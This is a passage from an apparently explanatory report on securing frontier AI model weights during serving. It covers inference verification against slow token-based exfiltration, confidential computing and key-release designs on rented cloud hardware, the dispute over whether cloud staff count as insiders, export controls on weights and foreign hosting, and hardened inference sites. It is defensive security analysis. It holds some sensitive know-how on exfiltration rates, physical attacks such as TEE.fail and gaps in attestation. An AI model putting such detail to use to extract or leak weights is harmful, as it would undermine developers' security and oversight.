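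Developers can make the attacker's task harder by generating the random numbers on a separate, isolated machine, so that someone who controls the server never sees the seed. They can also withhold token probabilities from customers, as Anthropic's interface does. Both simulated attacks relied on an outside accomplice who received these probabilities. A thief could still extract weights without them, but at a lower rate.

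### Anthropic's prototype and what can still get out

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both verification papers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype verifier that tests, on live traffic, whether answers came from the correct weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic so that each system can tell whether tokens were altered in transit. The signatures have already exposed one very rare and harmless fault. The replay is meant to detect a server that alters its tokens before signing them, which the signatures cannot reveal.

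Anthropic renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now sees several ways to gain confidence in the tokens. The prototype shows that a frontier developer can run such checks on real traffic, but not how well they would catch a thief. Anthropic has not said what share of traffic the prototype checks, how often the prototype raises false alarms, or whether anyone has tested it with a simulated theft.

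Very slow leaks would probably get past all of these defenses. Some of the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 2 TB would take roughly 530 trillion tokens, or a year and a half of the whole fleet's output. A compressed copy would take less time, but a thief limited to a few machines would need far longer, and newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one by then. An attacker could also run the model on the compromised machines without the developer's safeguards, instead of stealing the weights. Redwood Research considers this much less harmful than theft but still a serious problem. An outbound limit does little to prevent it.

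No workable cap on outbound data could contain a secret as small as an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. A thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere less secure needs only the key to decrypt it. Serving machines should therefore never hold keys that open backups or other sites' copies, and the keys they do need should stay in hardware that uses them without revealing them.

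## Running models on machines that other companies own

A developer that serves a popular model runs many of its replicas on rented hardware. The company that owns the machines controls the buildings, the repair staff, the firmware (low-level software that starts each component) and often a layer of software beneath the developer's own. Someone working at any of these points might read the weights without using an account the developer controls, so the developer's approval system and logs would show no sign of the access. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it expects this exposure to grow, because new computing capacity keeps coming from providers whose security is uneven.

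### Three ways to rent

A developer can rent virtual machines from a cloud company, each of which is part or all of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Software called a hypervisor creates the virtual machines and can normally read the memory of each one. The cloud company runs the hypervisor, so an administrator who misused it could copy a model's weights from memory while the model kept answering requests.

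Bare metal is a whole server without the cloud company's hypervisor. The developer installs its own operating system, so fewer cloud employees can get into the running machine. The cloud company still has physical access and usually controls the firmware. An earlier customer may also have tampered with the firmware, so someone has to check it before any weights arrive.

The cloud company can also run the model as its own service and sell the answers to its customers, an arrangement that gives it the most control. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on serving a model without showing its weights to the machine's owner, gives Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples.

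| Layer | Virtual machine | Bare metal | Cloud company's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and repairs | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud |
| Firmware | Cloud | Usually cloud | Cloud |
| Hypervisor | Cloud | None | Cloud |
| Operating system | Developer | Developer | Cloud |
| Serving software | Developer | Developer | Cloud, or both together |
| Starting and stopping replicas | Developer | Developer | Cloud |

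Developers put their strongest models in these services. In February, Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry among the products that a new set of Claude safeguards will support. When the cloud company runs the service, it also runs the network that the answers leave through, so a developer that wants to limit outbound data or replay sampled answers has to persuade the cloud company to set this up.

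Cloud companies restrict their own staff as well. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, so that no employee can log in to a customer's machine, and its service terms include this guarantee. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find such claims hard to verify, though the security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that a cloud company usually keeps administrative controls that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, even if no employee can log in to those machines.

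Some of the developer's protections also depend on the cloud company. One of the ten controls in Anthropic's February report stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's approved area, and another rejects sensitive operations from an unapproved network location, even with a valid password. The storage control relies on the cloud company's policy software. It works well against a thief with a stolen Anthropic account, but much less well against someone who controls that software.

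### Whether cloud staff count as insiders

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. That month Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 protections should stop. Claude was on sale in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, so its weights were presumably in many ordinary data centers. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these cloud companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and, if competent, could extract the weights.

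Part of Habryka's evidence came from Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, which describes what a data center would need to prevent its owner from accessing model weights. Habryka read the paper as a sign that the data centers Anthropic used did not yet meet that description. The inference is reasonable, but a company may also publish a design that its partners have already partly adopted.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections covered every deployment, including those in the cloud, and that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships. When Habryka asked whether this meant a cloud company could not extract the weights even with its executives' support, Clinton pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders.

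Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because of the same change. Karnofsky thought "insider" naturally covered people at other companies who have authorized access, and cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA in support. Habryka objected that everyone they had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka estimated that the policy would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats it protects against under the broader meaning, compared with 50 to 100 under the narrower one.

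The disagreement then narrowed. Karnofsky explained that they had been thinking of people with permission to use the weights, and did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had that permission. But the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include a technician who has no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky could not say why the policy used those words. There are therefore three possible readings, and Anthropic must show something different under each.

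| Who counts as an insider | Cloud technicians and administrators | What Anthropic would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff | In scope | A cloud company couldn't take the weights even if its executives ordered it |
| Anyone with access to the machines | Out of scope | Nothing about these people |
| Anyone with permission to use the weights | In scope unless they have permission | People who work on the machines without permission can't take the weights |

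Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met the third standard and was highly protected against partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no permission to use the weights. Karnofsky did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners. Habryka doubted Karnofsky's assessment because a technician's physical access does not depend on permission to use the weights. Neither published evidence that would settle the matter.

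A theft ordered by executives is the least likely version of this threat. It would be a serious crime against a large customer, and Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worth the risk within a year. An ordinary criminal group hijacking a cloud administrator's account is a more familiar danger. The policy promises protection against criminal groups, but under the second reading it excludes the administrator whose access they would be using. Customers could then learn little from the policy about how safe the weights are in a partner's data center.

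Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In its February report under the new policy, Anthropic still aims to stop corporate spies and still excludes some insiders from that aim, but it does not say whether those insiders can include a partner's employees.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing is a technical answer to part of this dispute, since it aims to keep the weights unreadable to the cloud company whatever its staff are permitted to do. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) describes three parties who want to hide things from one another. The developer wants to hide the weights, the customer wants to hide the conversation, and the cloud company wants to be able to assure both that it can see neither.

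Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design, which works as follows when a replica starts on a rented server:

1. The processor sets up a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a temporary key. The hypervisor can still start and stop this machine but can't read its memory.
2. The hardware measures the software as it loads, by computing a fingerprint of each part. If anyone has changed a program, its fingerprint changes too.
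3. The protected machine creates a pair of temporary keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the machine, can unlock it.
4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the fingerprints and the public key, and the machine sends it to the developer's key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If they match, it locks the key to the weights with the machine's public key and sends it back.
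6. The machine unlocks that key, copies in the encrypted weights from ordinary storage and decrypts them inside its protected memory.

A cloud administrator who copies the file from storage or intercepts the key in transit gets only encrypted data. If the administrator swaps the serving software for a version that leaks weights, the fingerprints no longer match and the key service does not release the key. The key service must also withhold the key from any machine in debugging mode, since debugging tools can read protected memory.

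Attestation normally happens only once, at startup, which is why NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says it adds no delay to individual requests. An attacker who breaks into the approved software after that check could still reach the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore asks developers to keep verifying attestations while the machines run and to record the results in a log that shows any tampering.

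### Where to put the key service

The developer has to decide who operates the service that releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It often checks attestations already | The cloud company, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, can change the rules |
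| The developer's machines elsewhere | The cloud company can't change the rules | The developer must build a secure service and protect its connection to the cloud |
| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | It is difficult to build, and the key can disappear when the machine stops |

The first option is the most convenient, but the cloud company holds both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. This option protects the weights from individual employees with limited powers, but not from the company as a whole. Meeting RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively means using the third option. A developer that uses several clouds may prefer the second because one service can apply the same rules everywhere. However, that service must correctly check attestations from several kinds of hardware, and a mistake in any of these checks could release the key to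 the wrong machine.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This suits a model that a few researchers use, but it would not suit the illustrative fleet of 6,250 replicas, which loads about 208 copies a day, or one every seven minutes. The key service would be online almost all the time, and an outage would stop failed replicas from restarting. The steady rate of loading does help with detection, because 50 requests in one minute from a single region would stand out.

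The developer also has to keep the list of approved software up to date. If the developer finds a flaw in an old version but leaves that version on the list, an attacker can run it, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. Separate keys for each region let the developer cut off one region without stopping the others, but they do little to limit the damage from a theft because every region's file contains the same model.

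### Who could still get the weights

Confidential computing reduces the number of people a developer has to trust, but it still has to trust some. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the company's protections are meant to stop and what they don't cover. The table combines that list with the risks in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper.

| Person | What happens if the protections work as designed |
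|---|---|
| Storage administrator who copies the weights file | Gets encrypted data |
| Host administrator who reads the server's memory | Gets encrypted data |
| Support engineer with ordinary diagnostic tools | Can't attach them to the protected machine |
| Administrator of the key service | Can approve a leaking program and obtain the weights |
| Programmer who hides a leak in approved software | Can obtain the weights, because the fingerprints match |
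| Chip company employee with access to signing keys | May be able to forge an attestation |
| Technician who tampers with the hardware | May obtain the weights |

The cloud company can also still switch the machines off, so the developer has to trust it to keep the service running.

The risk from programmers is especially hard to handle when the cloud company runs the model as its own service, because the developer worries that the serving software will leak weights and the cloud company worries that it will leak customers' conversations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting both companies inspect the source code and then build the program separately. If the build process always produces identical results, they can compare the two files to confirm that nobody added anything. Otherwise, whichever company built the program could have added a change without the other seeing it.

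Encryption during serving doesn't protect copies elsewhere, such as an unencrypted file left in the training store. The developer has to destroy that file after making the encrypted version, or guard it as well as the copies used for serving. The developer should also protect encrypted copies, because a thief can keep one for years and hope to steal the key or break the encryption later.

### What the chips protect

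Accelerators do most of the arithmetic, so the protection has to cover them as well as the main processor. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips both support confidential computing. In one Hopper mode that NVIDIA describes, each protected virtual machine gets a single GPU, which is enough for a small model, and the two exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer.

Blackwell extends the protection to groups of GPUs. On its HGX B200 and B300 servers, NVIDIA supports up to eight GPUs in one protected group, with encryption on the links between them. The factory builds a private signing key into each GPU, and no software can read it. The illustrative replica with 32 accelerators would need four such groups, and the developer would have to encrypt the traffic between them separately. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave links between accelerators out of their design, so a developer with a very large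 model can't copy that design unchanged.

These GPUs can't protect the weights by themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that they need a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. Thiergart and colleagues consider this one of the gaps between commercial chips and SL5, because Blackwell can't isolate memory or check code without relying on the host processor. If an attacker breaks the processor's protection, the GPU's own security features may not protect the weights.

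The draft asks for accelerators that control access to their own memory, so that the weights arrive encrypted and only the accelerator can decrypt them. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the host processor out of the trusted part of the system. Cloud companies can't add such features to chips they have already installed, and chip companies have to include them before finalizing a design, so the draft urges developers to negotiate years ahead.

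The protections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for Amazon and Google are on the host side, where Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Google's Confidential VMs isolate programs on the main processor. If an accelerator can't decrypt data itself, an operator can attach it to such an environment and block everything else from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because the weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a cloud's confidential computing service covers its Trainium or TPU chips, and has to find out, for each generation of chip, where the weights are decrypted and which connections they cross afterward.

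### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows a B300 server running Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters in an 8-bit format. Across 14 settings, which combined two prompt lengths with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, the server produced 1.0 to 7.5 percent fewer tokens per second, with an average loss of about 3.9 percent. NVIDIA's headline gives a figure of 98 percent of normal performance, but only two of the settings reached it.

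| Simultaneous requests | Loss with short prompts (1,024 tokens) | Loss with long prompts (8,192 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

A fleet of 200,000 accelerators would need about 8,000 more to make up for the average loss, or about 16,000 for the largest. These would be expensive, but the cost is modest for a measure that prevents many cloud employees from reading the weights. The loss figures come from the company that sells the chips and cover one model, which is much smaller than the illustrative one.

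NVIDIA got these results with serving software that it had helped to tune. Untuned software can be far slower, because sending each piece of work to a protected GPU takes extra time and some transfers that normally overlap have to wait for each other. Phala, which sells confidential computing, reports that in one demanding test the wait for the first token of an answer was 131 percent longer than normal, but only 2 percent longer after changes to the software. A redesigned loader also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model by a factor of 34, and faster loading gets failed replicas back to work sooner.

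### What physical access still allows

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest confidential computing protections from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. It required cheap equipment, a few minutes of physical access to a server and control of the server's operating system, all of which a cloud company's own staff could have. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, two attacks from the month before worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also worked on the newer type.

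All three chip companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. By that standard the products hadn't failed, but a developer may have bought them because it didn't trust the people in the building. Thiergart and colleagues list this exclusion as a gap. Their draft requires accelerators to resist tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and suggests that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

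In the same month, ANSSI (2025), the French government's cybersecurity agency, found that confidential computing makes attacks harder and reduces the amount of software a customer has to trust. But the agency judged the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack, and noted that it lacks security certifications. In May 2026, NIST published *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a first draft of guidance on confidential computing in the cloud.

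Confidential computing could therefore protect against most of the people at issue in the argument between Habryka and Anthropic, but not against the scenario Habryka described. An administrator who works remotely, or a criminal with that administrator's password, would find only encrypted memory. But if the cloud company's own executives sent a team into the building, that team could bring equipment and take its time. To stop them, the developer needs guards, cameras and locked racks that the cloud company can't quietly override.

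### Anthropic's own data centers

A developer can also take over more of the layers itself. On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added physical security for data centers and platform security to its security goals because it is building more of its own data centers and running more models on bare metal. Both areas are part of a longer list of improvements, and the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of that list by July 1, 2027.

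The two goals follow from the security work Anthropic is taking on. On bare metal, it no longer has to trust a cloud company's hypervisor, but it loses protections such as Nitro that a large cloud company has spent years building. It has to check for itself that each server starts with genuine firmware and that nobody can take control through the management network. In its own data centers, it also has to decide who may enter, who escorts repair crews and what happens to broken parts.

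Under Anthropic Direct, other companies will still provide the buildings for Anthropic's own sites and manage them. Some of these companies will have less experience with security than Amazon or Google, so moving to these sites could increase the risk at first even as it gives Anthropic more control. Until July 2027, Anthropic may be filling new sites while still completing the improvements meant to protect them.

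### Questions for a cloud partner

A contract that promises "industry-standard security" gives a developer nothing to check. A developer can use the following questions to request evidence that it can examine before sending any weights.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Who can touch the machines or change their firmware? | Job roles and headcounts, including subcontractors |
| Who can change the rules for releasing the key? | A test in which a cloud administrator tries to change them and fails |
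| Which hardware, firmware and security settings will run our model? | A record for each site, with a named owner for every item |
| Where do the weights travel unencrypted? | A diagram of every link between storage, processor and accelerators |
| Who watches repairs, and where do broken parts go? | Visit logs, video and destruction records |
| Can you move our model to another building or operator? | A clause that requires our approval |
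| How soon will you tell us about a break-in at your company? | A deadline in hours, and a joint rehearsal |
| How will we know that our weights are gone when we leave? | Deletion records, after we have disabled the keys ourselves |

The third question follows NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, which treats the exact hardware as part of the security claim and assigns an owner to each group of components. The first question should also cover the partner's own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements to pass down through every layer of subcontractors, because a repair firm unknown to the developer may have better access than anyone else.

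The developer can test some of the answers itself. It can start a replica with one harmless change to the serving software, or with debugging turned on, and confirm that the key service refuses it. The draft SL5 standard calls for testing a sample of accelerators before the developer accepts them, to check that the host can't read their protected memory and that they reject unsigned firmware. Physical security is harder to test from a distance because video and visit logs come from the partner, which could alter them. The developer may therefore want its own staff or an independent inspector on site.

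Finally, the developer should settle in writing whether the partner's technicians, administrators and executives count as insiders, and use the same definition in its public safety policy. If they count as outsiders, the developer has to show that its protections work against them. If they count as insiders whom the policy excludes from the threats it covers, the developer should state that in the policy, where customers and regulators can read it.

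## Deciding which countries may host the weights

The government of any country that hosts the weights has powers over the building and its staff that no contract can remove. A developer with customers around the world has to decide which countries may host a copy.

### Why weights go abroad

Some countries require companies to keep certain data, such as bank or health records, inside their borders. These data residency laws apply to the customer's data, but they can also force a developer to keep a copy of the weights in the country. If a law only requires a bank to store its records locally, the bank may still be able to send questions to a model elsewhere. If the law also requires local processing, a replica of the model has to run in the country. A developer should find out which kind of rule a customer faces before it opens a new region.

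Developers also go where they can get chips and electricity, which may be abroad when sites at home are full. Some customers, especially governments, prefer a model that runs in their own country even when the law doesn't require it.

### What a border changes

A foreign court or intelligence agency can order a company to hand over the data on its machines, and can sometimes forbid it to tell the customer. If the developer keeps its keys in another country, an order to the local data center company yields only encrypted files. An order to the developer's own local employees is more dangerous if any of them can approve access, so everyone who can release a key should live elsewhere. The developer's home government may have similar powers, but those apply to the developer wherever it puts the weights.

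Police or soldiers can also seize the whole building. Withholding the keys then stops new replicas from starting, but those already running still have the weights in memory. One remedy is to give each replica permission to run for only ten minutes at a time. If the key service doesn't renew that permission, the protected software erases the weights. However, a ten-minute network failure would then shut down the region. The measure also doesn't stop a host government from quietly attacking a running server while leaving its connection intact, and confidential computing may not stop that either.

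A developer also has weaker recourse if its weights are stolen abroad. At home, it can ask the police to investigate and the courts to punish the thief, but police in a host country are unlikely to help if the thief works for their government.

These risks add up across countries. Suppose each host country has a 1 percent chance of a theft per year, independently of the others. With ten host countries, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

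### Storing weights is different from using the model

A customer in Brazil can use a model whose weights stay in the United States, since only questions and answers cross the border. That customer could still misuse the model. Hosting a copy of the weights in Brazil adds the risk that someone who can reach the machine will steal them.

US export law has long distinguished between using software remotely and receiving a copy of it. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held that a company did not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code,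 license key or controlled technology.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS (2025) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. The government reasoned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance (reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

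The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporting their weights to any country would have required a license, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that BIS would have presumed against granting one. A standard estimate shows which models the threshold would have caught:

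**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

If the illustrative model uses all 2 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times the threshold. A closed model built like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens. Two weight files of similar size could therefore have received different treatment.

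The rule's exceptions largely determined which countries could host weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes one that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to any country not under an arms embargo. The rule also exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

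Outside the closest allies, the exception allowed only companies based in the United States or those allies to store the weights, in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on ownership and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified government data.

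Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

### What applies now

The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the rule was still in the federal code and found that Commerce should have submitted its decision not to enforce the rule to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters of closed weights that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration might review their past conduct.

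BIS ended most of this uncertainty on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for weights. The United States therefore no longer has a standing license requirement specific to closed weights, and the storage conditions tied to that category no longer apply. General restrictions on embargoed countries and sanctioned customers remain. For most other countries, developers now set their own policy on how secure a foreign site must be. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change the rule.

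The new rule focuses on chips and on who uses them remotely. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits. Advanced chips now require a license if they are destined for a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or risk losing access to future exports.

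A developer should therefore ask a foreign host about its other customers. If the host rents 1,000 H100s in the same building to a Chinese company, it may be unable to get replacement chips for the developer's replicas. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-based companies if the exporter reports the shipments.

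### The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models

The US government can also act against a single model without a standing rule. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went to fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

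The dispute was about misuse, not stolen weights. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official instead blamed the order on how the company had reacted to the government's concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

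Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order set aside the old distinction between storing weights and using them. It applied to a French engineer in California sending questions to a server in Virginia, even though the weights had not moved, so keeping every copy in the United States would not have protected Anthropic from it.

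Anthropic's statement does not mention deleting or moving copies stored abroad. A future order might require that, and it would take much longer than closing off access. A developer with separate keys for each country could disable the files stored in one country within minutes, and would have to shut down the replicas there at the same time. The developer also needs a substitute model for customers who must process their data locally. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

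### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

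China's draft therefore treats storage and use much as the AI Diffusion Rule did, while the June directive went the other way.

| Measure | Putting closed weights in a foreign data center | Letting foreigners use the model over a network | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule | License or exception, with storage conditions | Generally not an export | Mostly rescinded November 2026 |
| US directive of June 2026 | Not mentioned in Anthropic's account | Blocked for two models | Lifted June 30, 2026 |
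| US rule of November 2026 | No category for weights | Limits on chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies | In force, open for comment |
| China's draft | Covered for restricted models | Not covered | Draft, with advance registration |

A Chinese developer could avoid the draft's limits by serving foreign customers from China. If its model is restricted and its customers require local processing, it would need approval to deploy the model in their countries.

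### The Abu Dhabi campus

Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, shows how control over a foreign site can be divided. Under the plan OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025), G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the cluster, and OpenAI and the US cloud company Oracle would operate it. G42's chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser. The announcement did not specify which models' weights the cluster would hold.

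Microsoft has been more open about weights in the United Arab Emirates. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that a partnership with G42 could eventually involve transferring model weights. He said the company was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center with restricted entry. In November 2025, Smith wrote that Microsoft was using its chips in the country to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The weights of some closed models were therefore very probably there by then. Smith did not say whether they included OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest model.

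With American operators, fewer local people can reach the machines. The operators' nationality would also have mattered under the AI Diffusion Rule, which let US companies but not G42 store closed weights there. But it does not remove the host government's power over the building. The US government's main remaining influence is through chips. The November rule restores license requirements for a group of countries that includes the Emirates, and officials can attach security conditions to a license. To judge the site, an outsider would need to know who can release the keys, whether G42's staff may enter the rooms with the accelerators, and what happens to running replicas if the connection to the United States fails.

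### A procedure for choosing

A developer can take the decision in this order:

1. **Ask whether the weights need to be there.** If the customer's rules allow processing abroad and the delay is acceptable, serve the country from an existing site.
2. **Check the law on both sides.** This includes export rules at home, access powers in the host country, and the host's other customers.
3. **Grade the model.** Decide which attackers its weights must withstand, and whether the host government is one of them.
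4. **Grade the country.** Consider whether its government could secretly order a copy, whether its courts could stop that, and whether its police would pursue a thief.
5. **Match the hardware to the risk.** Find out whether protection covers the accelerators as well as the main processor, and whether it resists physical attack.

The table gives one reasonable set of answers.

| Model | Close ally with independent courts | Other country without an arms embargo |
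|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the best open models | Host with ordinary protection | Host with ordinary protection and keys held elsewhere |
| Current commercial model | Host with keys held elsewhere, and confidential computing where the chips support it | Host only if confidential computing covers the accelerators and the developer controls entry to the room |
| Most sensitive model | Host only in a purpose-built site with tamper-resistant hardware | Do not host |

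No model should go to an arms-embargoed country. The top row is lenient because a thief could download a better model for free. The middle cell on the right carries a real risk from the host government, and a developer that accepts that risk should tell its customers.

Suppose a bank outside the allied group wants a current commercial model, and its regulator requires local processing. The only local data center uses accelerators without confidential computing. The developer should not install the current model there, and should either offer an older one or wait for better hardware. If the regulator requires only local storage, the bank can use the current model from abroad immediately.

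Governments, laws and the ownership of data centers change, so each approval needs an expiry date and a named person who must renew it. An assessor can compare the list of approved countries with the key service's log. The log has to record where machines really are. Attestation does not prove this, because a chip gives the same signed report in any country. Timing can help, because an attacker can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a chip whose signed reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request is at most 400 kilometers away.

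## Serving the most sensitive models from a few hardened data centers

The main proposal for combining high security with wide use is to keep the most dangerous models in a few purpose-built sites and have customers everywhere send their requests there. Customers could then use a model even in countries where it is too sensitive to install. Thieves would have a few hundred well-guarded copies to target, instead of thousands in ordinary data centers.

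Companies currently do almost the opposite. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in accelerator memory, describes commercial inference as spread across many kinds of hardware, rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant regions. A spy doesn't need to break into a shared building, since a Chinese company can rent the server next door, as Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. A purpose-built site would prevent this because it would have no other tenants.

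Governments might also favor a few sites. If they agreed to limit what AI systems do, they would have to monitor every running copy of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that such monitoring may be possible only if the weights stay in a few places.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND calls its design a secure inference data center. It is an SL5 facility that runs finished models but does not train them. It is meant to keep the weights, algorithms and customer data secret and unaltered, even if the most capable states attack it.

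The site consists of separate zones, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. The zone that reads incoming requests is the most exposed, so it should hold no weights.

Data diodes connect the zones and can physically carry data in only one direction. In the common optical type, one end has a light source but no detector, and the other has a detector but no light source. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an attacker who takes control of it can change its rules, whereas reversing a diode would require adding the missing hardware. The drawback is that the receiving end can't confirm that a message arrived. Ordinary internet connections rely on such confirmations, but a sender using a diode has to repeat each message or add enough extra data for the receiver to repair errors.

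In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, engineers start from what the site is for and work down to individual circuits, including only the features the job needs. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), by Comer of RAND and Young, a consultant, shows what this kind of pruning can lead to. Comer and Young began with the losses a site must prevent rather than a list of known attacks. They listed every step in running an AI data center, removed the unnecessary ones and settled five design questions. The last two columns of the table give the likely consequences.

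| Question | Comer and Young's choice | What becomes harder for an attacker | What users or operators lose |
|---|---|---|---|
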